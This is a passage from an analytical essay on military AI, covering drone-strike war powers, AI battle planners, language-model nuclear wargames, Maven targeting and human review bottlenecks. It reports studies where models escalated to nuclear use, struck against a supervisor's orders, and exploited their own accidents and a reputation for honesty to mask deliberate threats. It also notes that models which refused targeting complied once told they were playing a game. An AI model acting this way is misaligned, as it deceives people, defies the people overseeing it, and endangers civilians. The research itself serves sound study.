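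These results count against the idea that a draft would keep leaders peaceful. They are weaker evidence about wars fought with robots, because Margulies compared wars fought by conscripts with wars fought by volunteers, and soldiers die in both. The forecast depends on how governments behave when almost nobody on their side is in danger.

A recent American case comes closer to this. On 2 September 2025 the US military bombed a small boat in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs, and killed 11 people. More strikes followed. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to get approval from Congress if hostilities are to last more than 60 days. When the strikes reached that limit, a senior official told the Washington Examiner that the law covered operations that put American service members in danger. Drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats'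 crews to endanger any Americans, so the official said the strikes were not "hostilities".

Officials also cited legal opinions from the Reagan and Clinton administrations, according to Roll Call (2025). Just Security replied that administrations of both parties had routinely treated air strikes as hostilities even when no American forces were at risk. In *The Boat Strikes Aren't Part of a War. They're Murder*, Harrison (2026) thinks the war powers debate misses the point, because she regards the strikes as summary executions.

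The case shows a government using the safety of its own forces as a reason for not asking its legislature, though it doesn't prove that the president would have held back if American crews had been in danger. It also shows that people can lose this protection without AI making any decisions, since remotely controlled drones were enough. Autonomy would make such operations possible on a larger scale and with fewer people who might object.

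### Schmidt's robots first and humans last

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, is more hopeful about the same technology. In a 2026 interview, *AI & Drones* (Gardels), he said that armies now send people in first, supported by technology, and that in future wars they will send robots first and humans last. He said the robots will absorb the enemy's fire and clear the ground. He quoted Robert Work's remark that "we are very stupid people" if the first one through a door is a person and not a robot.

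The war in Ukraine gives armies a strong reason to move soldiers away from the front. Schmidt said that Ukrainian drone units caused 96 per cent of Russian casualties in March 2026, and that Ukrainian forces value killing a Russian drone operator more than destroying a tank. Moving soldiers back could save many lives, and pessimists shouldn't treat this benefit as minor, even though conscripts replaced by robots lose some bargaining power.

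Schmidt said that machines would not also take over decisions to kill, and that people would keep the central role in "life-and-death decisions". But he then described people as mostly on the loop and not necessarily approving each shot. He expects every serious army to let drones finish an attack alone when jamming cuts their link. He also warned of an "asymmetry of restraint", his name for the pressure in the delegation game, and he doubts that democracies could resist it for long. He makes a firm exception for nuclear weapons, where he wants people to be able to question a system's output.

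So Schmidt's forecast differs from the dark one less than his first answer suggests, because it offers civilians much less hope than soldiers. He also has a commercial interest in the forecast, since his ventures White Stork and Swift Beat develop AI drones for Ukraine. In Schmidt's example, defences over the Strait of Hormuz stop 97 per cent of Iranian drones and missiles. If Iran fired 1,000 of them, 30 would get through, which is enough to sink a tanker or set fire to an oil terminal. Insurers would then raise their prices, ships would take other routes and energy would cost more, even for people far from the fighting. This has partly happened already. Gardels, in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, attributes most of the damage to the Gulf states' vital infrastructure during the Iran war to cheap drone swarms.

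Schmidt was less confident in an earlier essay, *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), written with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive. They suggest that people may not be the main targets in a war between AI systems. The machines would attack data centres and one another, and a side would surrender once its machines could no longer protect its technology and, finally, its people. War might become less deadly but just as decisive.

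The same essay raises the best objection to this hope. Wars usually end when one side can't bear any more pain. Machines feel none, and Kissinger and colleagues wonder what would make them stop. They compare such machines to a chess program that has no rule for when the game ends and could play on to the last pawn. They think machines might settle a dispute by dividing territory without a fight, or might give so little weight to individual lives that they start a war of attrition. They don't claim to know which is more likely.

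### Starting, settling and accepting a war

One answer to the last-pawn problem is that states fight over territory, security, religion or who will govern, which matter because people care about them. On this view, destroying machines can't settle a war by itself, and people keep a role however little of the fighting they do.

Suppose two countries claim the same island and each has 5,000 drones. After a week, the first has none left and the second has 1,000. The second country has won the battle, but the war ends only if the first country's government gives up its claim or can no longer pursue it. The government might instead build more drones, look for allies or encourage the islanders to resist. Deciding what the island is worth, what terms to offer and when to stop requires the kind of judgment that Goldfarb and Lindsay expect to remain human. A machine could propose terms, but someone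 must have the authority to accept them and the ability to make the acceptance last.

This is a good argument against the idea that nobody will decide anything. But it depends on the machines fighting for someone, and Zweibelson's superintelligence would no longer be doing that if it had aims of its own. People may also have less control over the start of a war than over its end, because of the danger of a flash war. Leaders may also come to rely on AI when they set their aims. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to change how leaders think about war and decide to start one.

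These people may be few, which makes the argument much less comforting. A president who decides to keep the island has a role in the war, and so does a general who advises him. Most citizens would have one only if the president needed their votes, money or service. In Forethought's worst case, one person commands an army of machines, so a human still decides everything. But most people would lose their share in the decision, so humans could keep control of a war while most of them kept only its costs.

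Because the result of a war depends on people accepting it, they can also become targets. If a country won't give up after losing its drones, its enemy may threaten something the country's people can't do without, such as power stations or ports. This fits Lindsay's worry about enemies who test a country's resolve on its civilians.

The islanders' position depends on what the winner wants. If it needs them to work in its factories and pay taxes, it has some reason to offer terms they can accept, and they can resist if it doesn't. If the winner wants only the harbour and can run it with machines, it has little need for their agreement and may find it easier to expel them.

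## Whether AI can judge as well as predict

Somebody would have to decide whether to expel the islanders or offer them terms. The four views of the human role differ first on whether AI could make a decision like that well. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to keep making such decisions because machines only predict, while Hill and Gerras see no inherent limit on what a machine could command.

Researchers can't observe judgment directly, but they can test activities in which officers show it. Officers draw up plans that would work with the forces they have. They weigh conflicting aims, such as protecting their own troops and sparing a town, without knowing how the battle will go. In a crisis, they try to respond firmly enough to protect their country without starting a war nobody wants. Software has done well in tests of planning but has behaved erratically in the other tests, partly because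 of how those tests were designed.

### Planning an air battle

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers worked beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets, and built tools to do part of the managers' job. In July the tools had to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A commander could not read some 300 solutions per problem, so someone has to decide how to rank them.

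The September experiment tested whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British crews and several AI tools planned air strikes, found new bases for aircraft after an attack, and worked out how to protect a disabled navy ship. According to the Air Force's results, given in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

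Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) why this comparison favoured the software. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews and software both received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but people forgot details that the best software retained. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use, which nobody will do for a staff in the middle of a battle.

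The comparison is also uneven, because the 97 per cent is for the best of several tools and the 48 per cent is for the crews in general. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew. Henley doesn't say how the evaluators decided that a plan was valid, or whether they knew which plans came from software.

Even so, the tools had to turn a commander's stated intent into a plan that allowed for risk, fuel, timing and routes. Staff officers spend years learning to do this, and it seems fair to count it as part of judgment. It is a limited part, since it was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing an executable plan. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

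In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for three of the steps in a follow-up called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission dominance* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task but completed five or six in that time with the software. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund said analysts were still working on the data. He reported faster decisions and more options but gave no figures for accuracy. He wants computers to prepare a "menu of decisions" for the general, who would then choose among plans the software had already selected.

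### The values inside a planner's score

COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory, shows how a test of planning can leave out judgment. A language model receives the mission, terrain and forces as text and images, and proposes courses of action within seconds. A commander can ask for changes. A simulator then plays out the plan, counts the losses on each side and calculates a total reward. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes this reward. A plan earns 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain, and loses 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats.

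In an invented example, a simulator scores two plans. The first attacks head-on, destroys six enemy units and loses two, which scores 60 − 20 = 40. The second goes around the enemy and seizes his only bridge for retreat, at no loss, which scores 10. The simulator ranks the head-on attack higher, but a commander who needs her whole force tomorrow, or who expects a surrounded enemy to surrender, would choose the bridge. Under the scoring rule, losing one unit cancels out destroying one enemy unit, and civilians, prisoners and next week's battle count for nothing. The people who wrote the rule made those judgments, whether or not they realized it.

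Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, compares this to the body counts that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated how many enemies they had killed, and only 2 per cent of American commanders in a later study thought the count was a good measure of success. He also objects that the simulator assumes perfect knowledge of where every unit is. A planner could become very good at winning in the simulator and fail when reports are late or false. Nobody can say how much worse it would do with such reports because, as Probasco and colleagues point out, researchers have adequately validated few models of battle except those based on physics.

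These are good objections to the score but weak evidence about the language model. Developers could subtract points for dead civilians, or drop the points and let experienced officers compare the plans. Gallitelli himself wants armies to use such planners, partly because they can offer dozens of plans when a staff has time for only two or three. But anyone who changes the points is deciding what matters. COA-GPT's tests measure how well a system pursues values people have already set, so a test of whether AI can weigh aims has to leave some of the weighing to the AI.

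### The first simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran imaginary nations. All five escalated their conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of their explanations cited the need to deter an enemy or strike first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The experiment compared the models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

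Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Changes in the scenario's framing strongly affected the models, and they couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents.

Both studies are now dated because they tested models far weaker than current ones. More capable models still had the problem at first. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including some built to reason at length before answering. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

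### Nuclear crises between AI leaders

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident.

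Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, appeared in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice pushed GPT-5.2 into it from a slightly lower level of escalation. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions or forms of surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly.

The models reasoned well about their opponents. They kept track of who bluffed, and Claude built a reputation for honesty when the stakes were low and then exploited it. But good reasoning didn't always lead to good decisions. In one game Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and in the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

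Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, so testers need to vary the time pressure.

The rules of the game make Payne's results less alarming. In each turn, the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A concession therefore mostly meant losing ground, whereas a real government can sometimes end a crisis by giving something up, as both sides did over Cuba in 1962. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and very willing to take risks. Payne had the models play both leaders and found that each model kept its own style, so the instructions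 don't explain everything. But no people played the game, and 21 games are too few for precise percentages.

### What makes a model escalate

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but didn't get it. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a border crisis. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. When League and Dawson finally told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

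Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed escalation on models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that the objective matters more, but they ran each version only a few times and admit they can't tell which explanation is right.

If they are right, the fault lies partly in what people leave unsaid. An order to settle a border dispute on Red's terms doesn't specify how much harm Red would accept to win the border. A human leader would probably assume that it isn't worth a nuclear war. In the terms of the earlier examples, the order includes one harm, losing the border, and the AI has to weigh it against another, the harm of war. Doing that sensibly is a good test of judgment, and these players failed it.

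A model with settled values should also give the same answer when asked the same question again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, tested this on eight models in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and each model answered every version of a scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

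All the models chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of their answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The five answers to each escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked such a model for advice once would not know that a second request might produce a very different answer.

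The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might also disagree with one another or change their own answers a week later.

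A change of language is harder to defend as a reason for changing one's mind. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest against one without them. A launch guaranteed victory, but in one version the country was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English, but never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese.

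Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to reason in. With the country already winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent in Japanese. The instructions didn't mention civilians or morality, but in Japanese the model often brought up the moral consequences, perhaps because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses so much on their victims. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, and four of these did so almost every time.

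GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these nuclear tests, and it looks like a different adviser in each.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country by choosing one of five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a fictional country through a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead the same kind of country with limited time | Every game |
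| Touchent, in English | Help a player win against an opponent who can't retaliate | Every answer |

A game contains many decisions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But they vary far too much to describe the model as simply cautious or aggressive. People also behave differently under a deadline or against a helpless enemy, so some of the variation may be reasonable. Still, an army can't predict from one test what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried.

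Few tests of crisis decisions have used the models of late 2026. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports an informal one that included Claude Sonnet 5.5. In its scenario, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians in the country the model leads, and destroying the battery would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 13 when they were French and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when it led the United States against China, but never when it led China against the United States.

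The smaller Haiku 5.5 showed a weaker version of the same pattern, but the larger Opus 5.5 didn't show it. The pattern is still a clear example of a judgment that no one chose, because nobody had told Claude to value French lives above Chinese ones. A government might also value its own civilians above an enemy's, but that would be a deliberate decision it could defend in public.

### When nothing real is at stake

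Models may also behave differently when they think a situation is a game. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick out people and other targets in drone and satellite pictures. The models usually complied, and in many cases they chose civilians as targets. Models that refused at first complied once the testers led them to believe they were playing a game. Touchent had also presented his nuclear decision as a move in a board game, because several models wouldn't answer when he asked directly.

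Simulations may therefore exaggerate what a model would do if it believed lives were at stake. This is only mildly reassuring, because an operator who wanted a strike could tell the model it was playing a game, and a model in a real headquarters might mistake a real crisis for an exercise.

League and Dawson note that wargames also give human players a strong bias toward action, and a player who launches a nuclear strike faces no real consequences. A high rate of escalation among models therefore does not show that they are worse than people unless people play the same game under the same rules, as in Lamparth's study.

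Even real crises are an uncertain standard. Payne thinks fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models which feel no fear may lack this restraint. But nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and he also considers whether the great powers have avoided using them in a crisis partly through luck.

*Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) concludes that open-ended wargames can expose failures in a model but can't show that it is safe to use. One reason is that the same language model may both play a country and decide what follows from each move. If it wrongly predicts that threats make enemies back down, it will make threats and then generate outcomes in which they work. Matlin argues that such games should not inform plans or crisis decisions without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for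 that use. This seems right. A simulated nuclear launch is a good reason to investigate a model, but a peaceful result is much less reassuring because a deadline or a new objective might reverse it.

### Similar models on both sides

If both sides used similar models in their decision cycles, the two sides might make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose two rival fleets are exercising near each other, and each side's software has a one in ten chance of mistaking the other's exercise for preparations to attack. If the errors are independent, both sides will be wrong at once one time in 100. If both use the same model and the same feature of the exercises misleads it, both could be wrong at once one time in ten. Each side would then put its forces on alert, which would seem to confirm the other's error. This is one way a flash war could start without any fault in the hardware. It could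 happen even if the rivals bought from different companies, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text, including Cold War writing on strategy.

Similarity could also help, because a model might understand a copy of itself unusually well. Payne's games between copies gave mixed results. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went beyond nuclear alerts and demonstrations. Two copies of Claude escalated to nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. Payne thinks each Claude believed the other's threats and responded by acting first, the opposite of what deterrence theory predicts. But each pair played only one game, and the scenarios were different. The Claude copies were fighting over a shift in power that gave one side a chance that might not return, while the GPT copies were in a slower dispute over an alliance.

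His simulated accidents may be more informative. They occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Some models also tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude reasoned that one of its accidents could serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, since the other side would assume both were planned. A human leader might think of this too, but might also call the other side to explain. A government that connects its forces to such a system has to consider whether the system would disclose a malfunction or try to exploit it.

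Threats did little to stop the escalation. After one side took a nuclear action, the other reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time. The game's rules encouraged this, but so would rewarding a real system for winning each exchange.

### The decision that governments have reserved

Governments have publicly reserved one decision in war, whether to use nuclear weapons, for people. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and US legislation also addresses the principle. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some version of this commitment.

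The agreement was a political statement without inspections or penalties, but it is still significant because the two rivals agree on little else about military AI. Neither had to believe that machines judge badly to accept it. A leader may want to keep this decision because no one else has the authority to make it, and that reason would still apply however much the models improved.

The statement covers less than it seems to. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning of attack might rely on a language model that has summarised the radar data, estimated the enemy's intentions and drafted three options, all of them military. The president would still make the decision, so human control would remain, but the model would have had a large part in it. The statement also doesn't cover the earlier decisions that create such a crisis, for example a decision to launch a conventional strike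 on a radar that the enemy needs to detect nuclear attacks.

### A test that could decide

Software can quickly draw up workable plans when people have prepared the data and stated the aim. Nobody has shown that it can weigh conflicting aims consistently or handle a crisis as well as experienced people do. Nobody has shown that current models can't do these things either, since almost all of the evidence comes from older models and from games without human players.

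A better experiment would give the same crisis to the newest models and to experienced officers and officials, with the same documents and time. Players would describe their moves freely, and concessions would sometimes work. In some versions the government's aims would conflict, so players would have to weigh them. In others a new fact, such as a secret peace offer, would make the original order pointless halfway through, and a good player would notice and ask for new instructions. The organisers would repeat each version many times while changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the language. Judges would then score the decisions against the government's aims without knowing which came from machines.

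If the models were as consistent as the officers and detected as often that an order was out of date, it would be hard to deny that they could judge in this sense, and Hill and Gerras's view would be much stronger. If the models kept following a pointless order, or gave different advice when the language changed, armies would have a strong reason to leave such decisions to people even where machines plan better. The test still couldn't show which aims a government ought to have. If one minister wants the island and another wants peace, a model can describe a compromise that each might accept, but a high score doesn't give it the authority to choose between their aims.

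The problem of unreal stakes would remain. An army could reduce it by running a model on the same live reports its staff receive during real operations, and sealing the model's advice until afterwards. Officers could then compare the advice with what they did and what they later learned about the enemy. They would never know for certain what would have happened if they had followed it, but over hundreds of air-defence alerts or supply decisions they could learn a lot about when to trust the model. Nuclear crises are too rare for this, so the evidence about them will have to come mostly from simulations.

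## How much AI has sped up the cycle and where people still slow it

Armed forces already use AI on live reports, mostly to find and strike targets rather than to advise governments in a crisis. The best figures from these operations are for single steps, such as one that has dropped from half an hour to seconds. Officials have been much vaguer about the total time from noticing a target to hitting it, which usually matters more in a fight.

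### From sensor data to a strike order

Most of the American figures involve the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main company involved. By 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, was feeding the system data from 179 sources, according to the think tank CSIS. No staff could review that much material. An executive at the satellite imaging company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

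As in the launcher example, vision models mark possible targets, an analyst checks the labels, and the software ranks the aircraft or guns available for a strike. All of this happens in one program, which shows each user only what their role and clearance allow. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), once a person has approved a strike, Maven sends the target's details and the order to fire directly to the computer system that controls the Army's artillery, so nobody has to retype coordinates. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that algorithms don't turn raw data into an approved target by themselves.

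Language models let users ask questions about all this material in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns in thousands of detections. For example, a vision model might mark a truck at the same bridge on nine nights, and a language model could connect the reports. Another tool helps staff with the normally slow process of working out which allies may see a document.

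An anonymous official at the government agency that made Maven's vision models said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again, which would make it 50 times faster overall. But this is one person's estimate, the official's agency has an interest in the result, and it is unclear which steps the estimate covers.

Adoption is easier to document than gains in speed. A Pentagon official said Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

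### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell is reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

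Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise in which developers and soldiers worked on the software together. The corps had practised with Maven in a series of exercises, Scarlet Dragon, which started with simulations and ended with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. The comparison is therefore between an exercise and a real war, in which the enemy hides and shoots back. Some interviewees had helped build the system. Probasco withheld details of how it worked because the Army was still using it, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

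It is also unclear who should be counted. At least 21 companies contributed software, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. If the 2,000 included everyone who supported the cell in 2003, a fair modern total might be well above 20. Even 200 would be a tenfold reduction, so the finding probably still holds in a weaker form.

The finding is about staff numbers, but later writers have sometimes treated it as a claim about time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the corps cut targeting time by a factor of 100. But even if 20 people can do the work of 2,000, each strike may take as long as before.

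Army leaders have a separate goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, each to strike a target or dismiss it. Nobody in Probasco's account had reached it. If a cell of 20 people made all of these decisions and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Soldiers in the exercises also noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and got the developers to improve it. In some cases operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. A count of staff or decisions doesn't include this work, and a smaller or busier cell might not have noticed the drop in performance.

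### The war against Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military and the Pentagon have released running totals of the targets American forces struck, including those in two CENTCOM fact sheets, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), the second dated 6 April. The daily averages below are approximate because most of the totals are rounded or are minimums.

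| Time since the start | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | 1,250+ | 250 |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 375 |
| 13 days | 6,000 | 440 |
| 38 days | 13,000+ | 280 |

The first day's total was far above the later daily average. Planners choose many of the targets for an opening attack before the war, so that day is poor evidence of how fast a staff can find new ones. The number of dynamic targets, which appear during the fighting, is better evidence. LatestLY reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, or about 105 a day and under a third of the total.

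Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that American and Israeli forces hit significantly more targets per day in the first days of the Iran campaign than in any of their other campaigns in recent decades. Israel hit about half as many at the start of its 2023 bombardment of Gaza. Airwars, which monitors harm to civilians, had to use the two militaries' own figures, and armed forces may count targets differently. One official statement describes about 2,000 munitions and 2,000 targets, which suggests that ten buildings on one airfield could count as ten targets. A high total also doesn't show that the targets were the right ones, as the bombing of a school in Minab on the first day showed.

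Officials have said less about time. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, said that AI could turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He didn't identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He also didn't say how long a complete strike takes. Sorting a day's intercepted messages in seconds would fit his description, even if the strike that followed took hours.

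Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate in May that his staff used to need 20 to 30 minutes to get an aircraft's crew top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats. AI tools now convert it to a lower classification and deliver it in two or three seconds, at least 400 times faster, while people supervise instead of handling each message. Conley said he had data showing that the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Iranian fire had brought down two American aircraft by the time he testified.

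This is a good use of speed because a late warning may be worthless and a false one usually causes only a detour, whereas an equally fast mistake in a strike order could kill people. The crew still decides how to respond to a warning.

The contribution of language models is the least certain part of the record. Claude was the only language model CSIS could identify inside Maven. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. That describes Maven as a whole, and vision models or older software may have done much of this.

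In a sworn statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, then credited a different model, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley said that Maven had "enabled" the strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and called this a testament to the efficiency that Grok had made possible. But he didn't explain what Grok did, as Terrill (2026) points out in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI, data center lawsuit*. Government lawyers had filed the statement to help defeat a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so Stanley had a reason to emphasise how much the military needed Grok. He also said that Maven's users put nearly two billion tokens (word fragments) a day through AI on the top-secret network, equivalent to as many as six million pages. That is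 heavy use, but it doesn't show how much time the models save in a strike.

### Ukraine and the lost radio link

Ukraine has developed its own battle-management software while fighting Russia. Kahn and colleagues name three systems, Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield reports and offer recommendations. Delta gives headquarters and units a shared map of friendly and enemy forces. GIS Arta helps assign artillery to targets, somewhat as a taxi service matches passengers with nearby drivers, so guns that are far apart can fire at the same target. Kropyva runs on tablets and gives gun crews maps and firing calculations.

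Enemy artillery often moves soon after shooting, so a shell fired minutes sooner can hit a gun that would otherwise have left. A shell takes only about a minute to travel 20 kilometres, which means most of the delay comes before the gun fires. Software can shorten that delay by quickly finding the right gun to fire.

People also drop out of the cycle when Ukraine's drones steer themselves at the end of an attack. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching its video, but the radio link can fail when the enemy jams it or when the drone descends behind trees or a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. The drone's computer then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it.

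Suppose the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from a truck and flying at 25 metres a second, so it flies the last 20 seconds alone. A person chose the truck, so this is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but nobody can call off the attack if civilians climb out. The pilot may have had several minutes to decide and may be able to react within a second, but reacting faster wouldn't help because the order to turn away can't reach the drone.

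Both armies also fly drones that the pilot controls through a thin optical fibre, which unwinds behind the drone and can't be jammed. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag, but it lets the pilot stay in control until impact. It wouldn't help where the problem is a slow decision, as when a ship's officer has two seconds to stop a missile.

Terminal guidance also gives armies a reason to let software choose who is attacked. If the drone loses the truck behind a building, it can crash, return or look for another target on its own. An army could adopt that last option to avoid wasting jammed drones, even if it did not want to make decisions faster.

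### The ten minutes that remain

Where the link works, human review tends to become the slowest part of the cycle once software speeds up the rest. Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes to prepare. Fifty of those minutes go to tasks that software can do, such as collecting images and matching weapons to targets, and an officer spends the other ten reviewing the result. If software makes those tasks 100 times faster, they take half a minute, and the cycle takes 10.5 minutes, ten of which are still spent on review.

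| | Software's part | Human review | Whole cycle | Review's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 50 min | 10 min | 60 min | 17% |
| **With AI** | 0.5 min | 10 min | 10.5 min | 95% |
| **With AI and no review** | 0.5 min | none | 0.5 min | none |

A hundredfold improvement in most of the work has made the cycle only 5.7 times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

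1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

times faster. Here *f* is 50/60 and *s* is 100. Even infinitely fast software could not make the cycle more than six times faster while the review still took ten minutes.

This explains much of the pressure on reviewers. The officer works as fast as before but now looks like the cause of almost all the delay. Making the software another 100 times faster would save less than half a minute, whereas halving the review would save five minutes. Abolishing the review would make the cycle 21 times faster and bring it close to hyperwar. Before AI, abolishing it would have cut the cycle only from an hour to 50 minutes, and few commanders would have thought that worth the risk.

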